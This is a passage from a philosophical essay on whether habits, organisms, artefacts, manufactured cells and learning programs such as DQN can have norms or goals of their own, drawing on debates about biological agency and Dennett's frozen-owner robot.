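In *The Enactive Approach to Habits*, Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese (2019) raise an objection to a theory they otherwise support. If a habit's norm is to maintain itself, self-maintenance would always seem to be good. Each cigarette would then be a success for the habit of smoking, even though smoking is a standard example of a bad habit.

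They reply that the problem arises only if one treats habits in isolation. An individual habit depends on the viability of the whole network, so it can be good for itself and bad for the person. They define a bad habit as one that significantly impairs a person's well-being by "overruling the expression of other situationally relevant habits". By this definition, a gambler has a bad habit if he is at the casino when he would otherwise be collecting his daughter from school.

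The reply is convincing for the gambler as long as his other habits survive. But suppose a heavy drinker has lost his job and most of his friends, and his remaining friends, evenings and daily route all revolve around one bar. His habits now support one another, and there may be few left that drinking overrides. Judged by coherence alone, his network of habits could be doing better than that of someone struggling to stop.

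Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese can still call his drinking bad because their definition mentions well-being. But the judgement then depends largely on well-being, which the persistence of the network does not explain. The definition also needs well-being to deal with cases like a violinist who practises six hours a day. Her practice overrules many of her other habits too, and whether this is bad for her depends on more than how many she loses. The health of the drinker's liver is a clearer standard, but it is a norm of the living body, which sensorimotor norms were supposed to go beyond.

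Giving up drinking is also hard to reconcile with the view that the highest goal is to maintain the existing organisation, because a person who quits may have to change his friends, his evenings and his idea of himself. One could say that he preserves his identity by changing it, but the theory then needs to explain which changes preserve an identity and which replace it.

### Whether habits borrow their norms from life

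The drinker's liver raises the further possibility that sensorimotor norms matter only because staying alive matters. A web of habits cannot exist without a living brain. Barandiaran and Rama accept that the body supports the sensorimotor organisation and that this organisation contributes to the body, but they hold that the two are distinct. They do not explain how biological norms carry over into behaviour, and note only that bodily processes can strongly influence an animal's goals.

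An activity can depend on the body without getting its norms from it. Chess players need oxygen, but oxygen does not make a move good or bad. Norms of habit and commitment can also conflict with those of survival, as when a hunger striker keeps to a commitment that damages his health. If habits and commitments had norms only as means to survival, his refusal to eat would simply be a malfunction. Such cases are good evidence that survival does not determine what counts as success in behaviour.

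The robot simulations do not show why success should matter to anyone. A living animal's habits have needs that are hard to separate from those of its body, but the simulated robots have habits without a living body. If the experimenters switch off the light that a robot has been circling, its pattern of circling may disappear, though the robot has no metabolism and cannot die. If self-maintaining behaviour is enough for a norm, this loss is bad for the pattern. Anyone who finds that implausible has reason to think the norms of real habits get at least some of their force from the living body.

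## Whether agency explains anything in biology, 2015 to 2026

A norm of metabolism or habit gives a standard for judging what an organism does. Some philosophers and biologists also claim that an organism's pursuit of goals helps to explain how its body develops and how its species evolves. Their critics reply that the pursuit of goals is itself something evolutionary theory has to explain.

### Organisms as participants in their own evolution

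In his 2015 book *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution*, the philosopher Denis Walsh criticized the modern synthesis, which combined Darwin's theory of selection with Mendel's theory of inheritance in the early twentieth century. In a passage quoted in *Autopoiesis, Thermodynamics, and the Natural Drift of Living Beings*, he complains that the synthesis ignores what organisms contribute to evolution and holds that only an "agent theory" can capture this contribution. *Forces, friction and fractionation* (Buskell and Currie, 2017) describes his alternative as a picture of the living world in which organisms are basic and purposes are real.

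In 2022 Walsh and the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek developed the idea into a general perspective on biology. DiFrisco and Gawne, who reject this perspective in *Biological agency* (2025), quote their definition of agency as the capacity of living systems "to participate in their own development, maintenance, and function". For Sultan and her co-authors, a goal is a state that a system reliably reaches or maintains by responding adaptively to a range of conditions. They think explanations that work upwards from a system's parts are incomplete, because the same parts behave differently in different conditions. In their view, biologists must also explain how the system as a whole adjusts its parts in pursuit of its goals.

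Moczek's research on dung beetles gives an example of an organism taking part in its own development. The gazelle dung beetle, *Digitonthophagus gazella*, lays each egg in an underground ball of dung, the larva's only food. The larva eats the dung, excretes into the ball and eats the mixture, which spreads microbes it got from its mother. Larvae of related beetles also repair parts of the ball that the mother built badly, according to *On the Reciprocally Causal and Constructive Nature of Developmental Plasticity and Robustness*.

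Rohner and Moczek (2023), in *Vertically inherited microbiota and environment‐modifying behaviors*, tested whether this work matters by repeatedly undoing it. They moved some larvae into fresh dung on days 4, 7, 10 and 13. To control for handling, they lifted the others out for about three seconds and put them back. The larvae moved to fresh dung became smaller adults. This treatment accounted for about 23 per cent of the variation in adult size, compared with 3 per cent for removing the mother's microbes. It reduced size more in males than in females. Males also had smaller horns, mostly because their whole bodies were smaller.

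The larva therefore helps make the conditions in which it develops. This could also matter for evolution. In *Plasticity, symbionts and niche construction interact in shaping dung beetle development*, Rohner, Jones and Moczek (2024) describe plasticity, the capacity to develop differently in different conditions, as a product of evolution that can affect later evolution by changing the variation on which selection acts.

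A later experiment gave only mixed support to the idea that the larva reworks its dung in order to grow better. McConnell and Rohner (2025), in *Environmental modifications of dung beetle larvae shape their growth and life history*, put eggs without maternal microbes into dung balls that another larva of the same species had already worked for eight days. The new larvae took nearly five days longer to become adults than larvae in fresh dung. Dung that had simply stood for eight days caused about the same delay, so the earlier larva's work brought no detectable benefit. Larvae even weighed more after a week in dung that a different species had worked. Perhaps a larva benefits only from reworking its own ball as it grows.

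These experiments tested how the larva's behaviour affects its growth. The researchers called the behaviour niche construction and could plan the experiments and interpret the results without calling the larva an agent.

### Something to explain, not an explanation

DiFrisco and Gawne accept that organisms behave in goal-directed ways, but they recognise only two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which past selection explains. The other depends on mental representations of goals, which only some animals with complex nervous systems have. A footballer can want to score although scoring has no direct connection with fitness. They see no further property shared by yeast, ferns and mammals that biologists need to call agency. In their view, past selection also explains why some insects lay eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water.

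A healing wound most clearly illustrates the charge that agency explains nothing. If someone says that the wound heals because the body is an agent with the goal of healing, no experimenter can test this by removing the agency, leaving everything else in place and seeing whether the wound still heals. The statement also does not predict when healing will go wrong, as happens in tumours. An explanation based on clotting, inflammation and cell division, however, identifies signals that an experimenter can block.

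DiFrisco and Gawne raise a similar problem for the claim that the whole organism causes its behaviour. In mammals, a small group of neurons largely controls the body's daily rhythm. To show that the whole organism was responsible instead, an experimenter would have to change the whole without changing any part, which is impossible. Larger structures do affect smaller ones. For example, the voltage across a neuron's membrane opens and closes its ion channels, and the flow of ions through them changes the voltage. But biologists study this by changing one thing and measuring another, and they gain nothing by calling the voltage an agent.

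DiFrisco and Gawne also argue that behaviour alone does not reveal a goal, since one could say that a stem cell that dies without developing had dying as its goal. This is an objection to the view, which *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) defends, that the signs of a goal-directed system are persistence and plasticity, meaning that it reaches the same outcome from different starting points. An adult dung beetle leaving a crowded pile of dung shows both. Obstacles may briefly force it back towards the pile, but it eventually gets away, wherever on the pile it started.

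A single stretch of behaviour does fit many goals, but experiments can rule some of them out. For example, a researcher could move the pile while the beetle is walking. If the beetle turned to avoid the new position, its goal would seem to be distance from the pile, and if it kept to its course, it would seem to be holding a direction. Such tests can identify what the behaviour is directed at, but not whether reaching it would be good for the beetle.

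DiFrisco and Gawne suspect that people see agency in cells because they see it almost everywhere. In a 1944 film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, two triangles and a circle move around, and viewers readily say that one shape is chasing or helping another. DiFrisco and Gawne concede that this tendency does not rule out agency in organisms. DiFrisco has kept to his position, telling Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, traditionally used to talk about human behaviour.

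### Agency as a phenomenon with mechanisms

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, posted on his website, the science writer Philip Ball argues that DiFrisco and Gawne mistake agency for a rival explanation, when it is a phenomenon with mechanisms, like photosynthesis. A chemist can describe photosynthesis as molecules absorbing light and passing on electrons, but nobody concludes that photosynthesis is unreal. Selection does not make the study of mechanisms unnecessary either. It produced eyes, but explaining vision still requires optics and neuroscience.

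Ball gives the example of a hungry fox that sees a hare. The fox may give chase, stay with its cubs or judge that a chase is unlikely to succeed. Selection has shaped all of these responses, so calling the fox's behaviour adaptive does not predict which one it will choose. Ball thinks a theory of agency could explain how an animal ranks its goals and resolves conflicts between them.

Ball also argues that people who see agency in the film of the triangles are right that it is there but wrong about whose it is, since Heider and Simmel planned the movements to suggest a story. This supports his opponents as much as it supports him, because it shows that something can move as if it had a goal when the goal belongs to someone else.

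Ball's comparison of the fox with a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, is weaker. He describes the phage as pursuing a bacterium, but phages cannot swim and generally meet bacteria by drifting into them. The neutrophil, a white blood cell that crawls after bacteria, is a better example, which Ball mentions in a survey for the John Templeton Foundation (2023).

Ball convincingly rebuts the claim that agency must be unreal if it has mechanisms, but he defends much less than Walsh and his co-authors proposed. He agrees with DiFrisco and Gawne that the influence of wholes on parts is mechanistic, and that some writers on agency have claimed too much. Photosynthesis is a useful concept partly because researchers can measure its rate and block its steps. Ball only hopes for a similarly useful theory of agency, so he hasn't yet shown what the concept adds to research, as DiFrisco and Gawne challenged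 its defenders to do.

### A test for cells, tissues and genes

Some biologists ascribe agency to the parts of an organism as well as to the whole. In a 2020 essay, the biologist Michael Levin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett described cells and tissues as agents with agendas. They meant that cells have the structure to use information in performing tasks, beginning with self-preservation, not that cells are conscious. Bourrat and Barron (2026) agree in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* that some parts of an organism might have goals, but they want a way to exclude others.

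They propose a thought experiment in which one moves the thing in question somewhere else in its normal surroundings, meaning the conditions with which it usually exchanges material, energy or information. If it can maintain itself there and, where applicable, reproduce, it is a candidate for having goals. If it can do so only in one position within a larger system, any goals probably belong to that system.

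| What is moved | What happens | Candidate for having goals? |
|---|---|---|
| A human gene | The cell does not copy it unless it is in a suitable place in the DNA | No |
| A human chromosome | The cell can copy it inside the nucleus but not outside | Only within the nucleus |
| An autonomous retrotransposon, a stretch of DNA that encodes the means of copying itself | It can make copies elsewhere in the cell's DNA | Yes |
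| A free-living cell, such as a bacterium | It survives and divides | Yes |
| A cell from an animal's body | Many types survive and some divide, but a long motor neuron soon dies | Often |
| A tissue or organ | It usually dies unless it is reconnected to a blood supply | Generally no |
| A whole organism | It usually survives and reproduces | Yes |
| A honeybee colony | It continues to grow after a beekeeper moves the hive | Yes |

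The answer depends on what counts as normal surroundings, and Bourrat and Barron admit that this choice is partly arbitrary. Organoids, small organ-like structures grown from stem cells, seem to be a counterexample because they live outside the body. Bourrat and Barron reply that an organoid left at a random spot in the laboratory would die, so it fails the test even if the laboratory is its environment.

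Passing the test does not show that something has goals, and Bourrat and Barron do not claim that it does. They consider only the goals of survival and reproduction, and set aside whether the candidate represents a goal. The test is closest to the individuality condition in the 2009 definition of agency. It does not measure whether the thing regulates its interactions with its surroundings, and a retrotransposon may copy itself without adjusting to anything. A cancer cell that spreads through the body would pass more easily than a healthy nerve cell, which seems right because the cancer cell's survival depends less on its place in the body.

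### What a goal leaves out

A part that fails the test may still be easier to understand in terms of a purpose. A complete mechanical explanation of the heart would take a whole book, covering the flow of blood through elastic vessels, the chemistry of muscle and the action of nerves. Bourrat and Barron point out that for many purposes it is enough to say that the heart is for pumping blood. They call an explanation in terms of goals or functions teleonomic, and one that sets out the mechanism step by step algorithmic. Biologists can use either kind whether or not what they are explaining is a candidate for having goals. For example, they can describe a gene as trying to spread, although it fails the test.

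Teleonomic explanations are short and can suggest hypotheses. If a biologist supposes that a structure is for cooling, she can check whether it has the properties a cooling device would need. But these explanations are short because they leave out details that may matter. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen and raise her young, which hid how much the workers collectively control her. In the 1960s, the idea that animals act for the good of their group drew attention away from competition between individuals. A biologist may also forget that the goal was only a convenient description.

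By this reasoning, a cell could be an agent, but a tissue usually could not. Researchers could still describe a tissue as if it had a goal, if the description helped them. *Mind Everywhere* defends goal-based models of living systems on such practical grounds. It argues that nobody would design medical treatments from a model of the smallest constituents of space, so biologists already choose a level of description that suits their experiments. That is a fair reason to try goal-based models of tissues, but their success would not show that tissues have goals, just as the success of selfish gene theories does not show that genes are selfish.

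### What the dispute means for norms

This dispute mixes three questions: whether organisms have goals, whether those goals cause anything, and whether it is useful to talk about them. Answering one does not settle the others. The heart example shows that talking about goals can be useful where there is no goal, and a bacterium might have a goal even if biologists learned more by ignoring it.

Sultan and her co-authors want the pursuit of goals to explain development, so their proposal seems to work only if that pursuit is a cause. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, likewise requires a scientific account of agency to show that explanations cannot do without it. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, argue that a whole organism can be a cause. An organism persists as a pattern of activity while its matter changes, they say, so it makes little sense to pick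 out one part as the real cause. But biologists sometimes seem able to pick one out, as with the neurons that control the daily rhythm. And even if the whole beetle larva causes its dung to change, its goal need not be a further cause alongside its jaws, gut and nervous system.

The same distinction applies to evolution. According to *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, past selection may leave much of an organism's internal organisation undetermined, but that organisation can influence how the lineage evolves next. This is a good reason to study whole organisms. But the influence comes from the organism's organisation, and *Autopoiesis, Thermodynamics, and the Natural Drift of Living Beings* argues that a theory without purposes can take account of that.

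The norm-based accounts depend on whether organisms really have goals or norms, not on whether goals are causes or whether talk of norms speeds up research. Barandiaran and Egbert called their model cell's norms virtual because the norms have no effects of their own. They can therefore accept that nobody could remove a norm in an experiment and watch what happens.

DiFrisco and Gawne require a goal to be linked to some detectable feature of the organism other than the outcome of its behaviour, and they doubt that this is possible without natural selection. In the norm-based accounts, that feature is what the organism needs to maintain itself. In the model cell, for example, the reaction rates determined the lowest food concentration at which the cell could survive, regardless of how it swam.

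DiFrisco and Gawne also cite the 2009 definition, among other works, as requiring an agent's behaviour to have internal causes. They object that a moon's interior affects how much the tides heat it, yet nobody calls a moon an agent. But the definition requires much more than internal causes, and it excludes both moons and rocks because neither has a self-maintaining network.

A more serious difficulty concerns regulation. As *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* presents the organisational account, regulation may establish an organism's goals, but the body's present organisation does not fully determine how that regulation works. Something else must have shaped it, and natural selection is the obvious candidate, as it was for *E. coli*'s attraction to useful chemicals.

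The standards of self-maintenance and selection can also conflict, as they do in spawning salmon. DiFrisco and Gawne's example is male *Antechinus*, small Australian marsupials that mate frantically and die soon after the breeding season, although males that researchers kept from mating lived longer. They say that biologists can tell whether the behaviour is adaptive only by checking whether males that mate this way leave more offspring. That is true, but biologists can also measure whether the behaviour helps the male stay alive, and it does not. They can measure how well a male does by each standard without deciding which one, if either, is his own.

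## Whether a norm set by a maker can become the artefact's own

Nobody designed *Antechinus*, so a biologist who wants to know which standard belongs to the animal has nobody to ask. A machine usually has a maker who can explain what it is for. This is the basis of the usual argument that artefacts have no norms of their own:

1. Every standard by which an artefact succeeds or fails comes from its designers or users.
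2. A standard that comes from outside a system is not the system's own.
3. Therefore, no artefact has norms of its own.

Barandiaran and colleagues wrote that systems which only satisfy norms imposed from outside, for example by optimising an externally fixed function, "should not be treated as models of agency". Suppose an engineer scores simulated robots by how long they stay near a lamp, and keeps the best ones. Being near the lamp is good only by the engineer's score, and a robot that wanders into the dark loses nothing by it. Barandiaran and colleagues wanted researchers to build models in which the agent benefits or suffers from its actions in a way that affects whether it can continue.

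The argument depends on the phrase "comes from", which can refer to what brought a standard about in the past or to what the standard depends on now. The coffee machine's standard, for example, depends on what its users want now. The argument is valid only if the phrase has the same meaning in both premises.

If "comes from" refers to origin, premise 2 is doubtful. A child learns table manners from her parents, but if she is later annoyed with herself for slurping soup when alone, the standard seems to have become hers. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this when they write that a social norm may originate partly outside an individual, but that the individual internalises it, acts on it, and is affected by success or failure.

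If the words refer to present dependence, premise 2 is more plausible, but premise 1 becomes a claim about the artefacts people have built so far. Barandiaran and Egbert write that designers, observers or users have "thus far" always supplied the norms of artificial systems, which leaves open whether someone could build an exception.

### The robot and its frozen owner

In 1987 Daniel Dennett challenged the contrast between organisms and artefacts by arguing that organisms' purposes are derived too. He wrote mainly about meaning, or what makes a thought or signal be about something, but his argument applies equally to purposes.

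One of his examples is an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. If it accepts a worthless metal disc of the same size, it has made an error. Its owners might move it to Panama, where a local coin, the quarter-balboa, passes the same test. If they chose the machine because it could recognise that coin, accepting one is a success, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

Dennett imagines somebody who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and has herself frozen in a capsule. The capsule needs protection and energy for about four hundred years. A fixed shelter could not move if somebody built a road through the site, so she has a robot carry the capsule. The robot has to find energy, recognise danger and deal with other robots that may compete for the same supplies. She can't foresee all of this or give orders while frozen, so the robot must form its own plans, and some of them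 may conflict with her wishes.

The argument from derived norms implies that the robot's purposes are only its owner's. Dennett replies that people are in the same position as the robot, because natural selection shaped their bodies as what the biologist Richard Dawkins called survival machines for genes. If the robot's purposes are derived because its job is to preserve its owner, then human purposes are derived too, because the human body's job is to preserve genes. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls being dumbfounded that philosophers dismissed this as too radical to take seriously, since the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

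Even if the biology is uncontroversial, the two cases differ because the robot's owner wants to see the future, whereas a gene wants nothing and so has no purpose to pass on. Dennett held that the purposes of natural selection are as real as ours and only harder to notice, because selection works on such a different scale of time and size. But he is then using "purpose" for something that need not matter to anyone.

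The argument works better as an objection to premise 2. People are the clearest example of beings with purposes of their own, and natural selection helped to shape what they want. If an outside origin kept a purpose from being one's own, people would have no purposes of their own. Dennett accepts that all purposes are derived in this way. Anyone who finds this hard to believe has a good reason to reject premise 2 as a claim about origins.

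Dennett's story can also be extended so that the capsule fails after a hundred years and the owner dies, but the robot cannot detect this. It keeps recharging its batteries and avoiding danger, which is now pointless by the owner's standard. Whether recharging is still good for the robot depends on whether the robot has a good of its own.

### What is good for a car

Basl and Sandler, in *The good of non-sentient entities*, argue that nearly all artefacts have a good of their own if plants and bacteria do. They began with synthetic organisms, which are both organisms and artefacts. They say an entity has a good of its own if things can benefit or harm it regardless of anyone else's interests. Acid rain, for example, is bad for a sugar maple even if nobody cares about the tree. The maple cannot take an interest in acid rain, because that would require a mind, but avoiding it is still in the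 maple's interest.

The argument relies on the selected-effects account, on which a maple is organised towards certain ends because its parts were selected for what they did. Whatever helps the tree reach those ends is good for it, and whatever hinders this is bad for it. But people also select the parts of artefacts for what they do. A wheelbarrow has two handles about three feet apart because that makes it easy to push. If a history of selection is enough to make things good or bad for the maple, it seems to be enough for the wheelbarrow too.

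Basl and Sandler look for a difference that would exclude the wheelbarrow. They argue that limiting goods to living things is arbitrary unless someone can say what about life matters. The ability to respond to damage does not exclude all artefacts, because a computer speeds up its fan when it gets hot and isolates files that may contain a virus.

Preston, in *Synthetic Biology*, appeals instead to natural origins, drawing on a tradition in environmental ethics that gives moral weight to the naturalness of wild nature. Basl and Sandler report his argument that synthetic organisms depart from the Darwinian principle of descent with modification. They reply with the example of an organism that has only the genes it needs to survive, repair itself and reproduce. Taking away its nutrients would be bad for it, and they see no reason why this should depend on who put the genes together.

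They also argue that an artefact can have a good of its own even if people made it for their own use. People bred some dogs to catch rats, but breaking such a dog's leg is bad for the dog as well as for its owner. Similarly, alkaline soil is still bad for blueberry bushes bred for tastier fruit.

Their best example concerns the maker's intentions. If parents could predispose their child to become a musician, and the child grew up wanting to be one, the parents' intentions would help explain the goal, but the goal would still be the child's. This is a convincing case against premise 2, because it shows that explaining where a goal came from does not settle whose it is. But it doesn't show that a wheelbarrow has goals. The child has desires and can be disappointed, while the only reason to attribute a good to the wheelbarrow is the history of its parts.

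Basl and Sandler accept that cars, computers and even bombs have goods of their own. If humans went extinct, they suggest, rusting would still be bad for the abandoned cars. They add that an entity must have a good of its own to have moral status, but that having one is not enough, so people may have little or no moral reason to look after a car. If a wheelbarrow has a good that nobody needs to respect, anyone who thinks people should respect the good of a maple must give a further reason.

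### Replies from defenders of the difference

A defender of the difference can deny that design is selection in the relevant sense. The first wheelbarrow had handles because its inventor expected them to be useful, not because earlier wheelbarrows with handles had done well. On Millikan's account, such an item can still derive a function from its maker's intention, but that is the kind of dependence premise 1 describes. This reply is weaker for later wheelbarrows, which are copies of successful ones.

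The maker's intention is not a clear standard either. Boorse objected to Wright's theory with the case of a man who breaks a dog's leg to cause it pain. It would be strange to say that causing pain is the fracture's function. Basl and Sandler reply that an intention and an action are not always enough to give something a function. For example, someone in a hurry may use a laptop to hold a door open without making that the laptop's function. They admit they have not worked out which intentions are enough.

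Another response is to ground the good of organisms in something other than selection. Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, opposes this. He calls it a "central dogma" of environmental ethics that organisms have goods of their own that deserve moral consideration, while artefacts do not. He and Sandler think that without a history of selection, any claim about what is good for a tree would be arbitrary. But on the organisational account, what is good for a tree is whatever helps it maintain itself.

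The two accounts can conflict when applied to the same cell. Biologists have engineered yeast to make a precursor that chemists can turn into the malaria drug artemisinin. The added genes are there because they help to make the drug, so by Basl and Sandler's reasoning, making more of the precursor seems to serve the yeast's good. But making it also takes material and energy that the cell could use for growth. If the cell made so much that it could no longer repair itself, it would be dying even though the biologists' design was working. It seems more natural to say that this would be bad for the yeast, even though it would be good for the biologists.

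### A manufactured cell

On the organisational account, a system's norms depend on what keeps it going now, so its origin does not settle whether it has norms of its own. Suppose chemists assemble a cell from bottled ingredients, and it then feeds, repairs its membrane and replaces its enzymes. It will break down if its food runs out, and its needs would stay the same even if the chemists lost interest in it or died. On this account, the cell has norms of its own, just as a bacterium does.

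Versions of the account differ slightly about when the norm becomes the cell's own. Under the 2009 definition, the cell is an autonomous system as soon as its processes support one another. Under the conditions of Mossio and colleagues, because the chemists made the first enzymes, those enzymes might have no function until the cell had begun to maintain them.

Jonas's objection that people give an artefact its identity does not apply to this cell, because the cell maintains the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.

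The example also suggests how a maker's norm could become an artefact's own. Suppose the chemists want the cell to stay close to a red dye so that they can see where it is. They could build it to swim towards the dye, as *E. coli* swims towards D-fucose. The cell would then have the goal the chemists chose, but reaching it would do the cell no good. Alternatively, they could build the cell so that it needs the dye to repair its membrane. Swimming to the dye would still give the chemists what they want, but it would also keep the cell going, even if they no longer cared where it was.

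### Three tests of ownership

Three questions help to show whose norm it is: who or what caused it, who or what would be harmed if it were violated, and what sustains it now. Harm here does not require feeling. A cell is harmed if it becomes less able to maintain itself, although Hume's question of why that should be bad for the cell remains open.

| Norm | Who or what caused it? | Who or what would suffer? | What sustains it now? |
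|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat should keep a room at 20 degrees | The manufacturer and whoever set the dial | The people in the room | Their wish for that temperature |
| A sheepdog should keep the flock together | Natural selection, breeders and a trainer | The farmer, and perhaps the dog | The farmer's needs, and perhaps the dog's habits |
| A sheepdog should eat | Natural selection | The dog | The dog's metabolism |
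| A manufactured cell should take in food | The chemists who designed it | The cell | The cell's metabolism |

The chemists who made the manufactured cell do not get hungry when it runs out of food, so the cause of a need does not by itself determine whose need it is. If it did, the cell's need for food would belong to the chemists, as the thermostat's setting belongs to the people who chose it. On the other two tests, the cell is more like the dog that needs to eat than the thermostat.

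Herding is a mixed case. It began as a variation on the hunting behaviour of wolves, and breeders and trainers developed it to get help with sheep. If a dog herds only when a farmer commands it and is just as content without sheep, the norm is still the farmer's. But some dogs that have never worked with sheep try to round up children, and become restless if they are stopped. To the extent that herding has become part of how such a dog lives, a standard that people bred into its ancestors has also become its own.

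Having something to lose by breaking a norm is not enough to make the norm one's own. A prisoner who must salute his guards will suffer if he refuses, but the guards sustain the rule, and he may reject it completely. A robot vacuum cleaner would be in a similar position if its maker fitted a device that destroyed it whenever the floor stayed dirty. Cleaning would then maintain the robot only by preventing the device from going off, and the robot would be better off without the device, whereas the manufactured cell would not be better off without its metabolism.

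Sustaining a norm is not enough to make it a system's own either. Nail-biting keeps itself going, but a person may lose nothing by stopping. The best candidates for a system's own norms are therefore standards that its organisation sustains and whose violation harms the system. This is close to the 2009 definition, and a manufactured thing could meet it.

### Goals learned from reward

Programs that learn are a harder case, because their makers do not specify everything they should do. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that some kinds of machine learning give goals to a whole system, while others give only functions to its parts.

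Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that, roughly, behaviour is an action when it results from learning to respond to an inner state that indicates something about the surroundings. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets performs an action because it has learned to peck when its visual system detects one. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a program that sorts images into 1,000 categories, would also count as an agent. During training, AlexNet guessed the category of an image, then received the correct label and adjusted the connections in its network to make that answer more likely. It learned to respond to pandas in the way Dretske's theory requires, but it does not seem to be pursuing anything.

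This method, in which the program receives the correct answer each time, is called supervised learning. Reinforcement learning provides a numerical reward instead. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, received the screen image and the score, but nobody told it which move was correct. Its moves also affected what it saw next, whereas AlexNet's answer about one image did not affect the next.

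DQN learns to estimate how many points will eventually follow from each move. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be its estimate for taking action *a* in situation *s*. After the move, it calculates the error

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is the new situation and *a*′ is the action that seems best there. The number *γ* reduces the value of later rewards. If the error is positive, the program raises its estimate for the move it made.

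Suppose that the program can either pick up a coin, which scores 1 point and ends the round, or open a door, which scores nothing but leads to a chest worth 10 points. Let *γ* be 0.9, let all the estimates start at zero, and let the program correct half of each error. When it first opens the door, the error is zero, so its estimate for the door doesn't change. When it then opens the chest, the error is 10, so its estimate for the chest rises to 5. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for the door rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never exceed 1, so the program now opens the door because it can open the chest afterwards.

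Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and considers it essential to agency. In his view, a system is an agent if it has learned to produce some of its outputs selectively, through a process that takes account of how its outputs affect what happens to it next and that promotes a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode. This leads him to some surprising verdicts:

- A program that calculates the best route from a map its programmer supplied is not an agent, because it has learned nothing.
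- A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is not usually an agent, because its choices do not change the situation it faces next.
- A trained program that can no longer learn is still an agent, because its earlier learning explains what it does.
- A program trained by supervised learning to copy an agent's every move is not an agent, although the two behave identically.

The last verdict makes agency depend on history, as the selected-effects account makes function depend on history. Butlin accepts that Swampman would therefore not be an agent when he first appeared.

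Butlin also explains how learning creates norms by comparing it with natural selection. Learning preserves the connections in AlexNet that help it give correct answers, so those connections have a function. In DQN, learning preserves tendencies to act because of what they contribute over a whole game. Explaining a move therefore means referring to what the whole program is trying to achieve, which is why Butlin attributes a goal to DQN itself.

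This is a good case for saying that DQN has a goal, meaning an outcome its behaviour is directed at. Its own learning, rather than a choice by the engineers, explains why it opens a particular door. It is much less clear that the game score is DQN's own norm. The score looks very much like the externally fixed function that Barandiaran and colleagues had in mind. Butlin sets aside their 2009 definition as too specifically biological, although it does not mention life.

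The tests of ownership suggest that the game score is not DQN's own norm. Engineers chose the score as the reward, and a low score does not make the program any less able to keep running. If they reversed the reward so that losing points counted as a gain, DQN would learn to lose and would do just as well by the new standard as it had by the old one, with no further standard by which it would be failing. By contrast, if somebody rewired a rat's brain so that hunger acted as a reward, the rat might learn to avoid food, but it would then starve, and so fail by a standard that the rewiring had not changed.

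Butlin could reply that natural selection set the rat's rewards just as engineers set DQN's. That is true of the rewards' origins, as Dennett argued, but the rat also has a body to maintain, whatever its brain rewards. The engineers could give DQN something to lose by deleting it whenever its score fell too low, but DQN would then be like the prisoner, because the engineers would still be sustaining the rule.

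### Whether agency can be computed

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that programs and organisms differ in principle. They define an algorithm as a finite set of symbols encoding operations that a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer, could carry out, and a machine as a physical system that implements algorithms. On their view, no such machine can be an agent.

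Jaeger and colleagues begin their argument with the problem of relevance. A crow landing in a street might notice the colour of the cars, the shape of the clouds, a dropped sandwich and an approaching dog. Before it can decide what to do, it has to pick out the few things that matter. Jaeger and colleagues say organisms live in a "large world", where clues are often ambiguous and there is no complete list of what might be relevant. An algorithm works in a "small world", where its rules already determine, explicitly or implicitly, what problems can arise.

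They then argue that things are relevant only to a system with goals. An organism has goals of its own because it must act to stay alive, but a machine has only the purposes people impose on it. A program therefore never faces the problem of relevance.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that an organism's goals, the actions it can perform and the opportunities its surroundings offer all influence one another. A crow that learns to open bins, for example, can treat them as a source of food and may begin to look for them. They call this process impredicative, meaning roughly that each element is defined partly by the others, so none can be fixed first. They conclude that no algorithm can capture the process completely, although algorithms can simulate parts of it.

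Mutual dependence by itself does not prevent computation. In the 2010 simulation, the bacteria had no sensors, and their metabolism, movement and food supply affected one another. A computer calculated these effects in small steps. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the modellers decided in advance which chemicals and actions were possible, while real organisms find new possibilities. This is true of the simulation, but it is much harder to show that no fixed set of rules could produce those new possibilities. DQN found ways of playing that nobody had written down, yet Jaeger and colleagues could call these implicit in its rules. Their claim is difficult to test unless they can say what a program would have to do to go beyond its rules.

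The step from goals to relevance also cannot support the argument from derived norms, because it assumes that argument's conclusion. Jaeger and colleagues say that machines cannot find anything relevant because all their purposes come from outside. Someone who thinks a machine could acquire purposes of its own would reject that premise.

Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to programs and the machines that run them. A manufactured cell would maintain itself by chemical reactions, as a bacterium does, and would not implement an algorithm. Jaeger and colleagues base their argument on how a system is organised, so it gives no reason to think that having a maker is a disadvantage.

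*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead defines an agent, whether natural or artificial, as something that can model the outcomes its actions would have. A chess program that compares the results of possible moves seems to have at least a simple form of this ability. Jaeger and colleagues also think that agents must anticipate the consequences of their actions, so the disagreement here is about whether a program can really do that.

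The definition is a reasonable account of planning, but it does not explain why one outcome should be better than another for the system that plans. A chess program can compare a win with a loss without having a stake in either. The definition may also exclude *E. coli*, which can follow a sugar gradient without modelling alternatives. It would then count the chess program as an agent but not the bacterium, even though only the bacterium has something to lose.

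## Robots, synthetic cells and language models judged by the 2009 conditions

A chess program has nothing at stake in its games, but researchers have built robots that must keep an internal quantity within limits, and bacteria with genomes designed on a computer. Under the 2009 definition, such a system is an agent if it is an individual, is the active source of its interaction with its surroundings, and regulates that interaction by its own norms. Whether a limit can count as one of the system's own norms depends largely on who or what set it.

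### A robot that recovers from inverted vision

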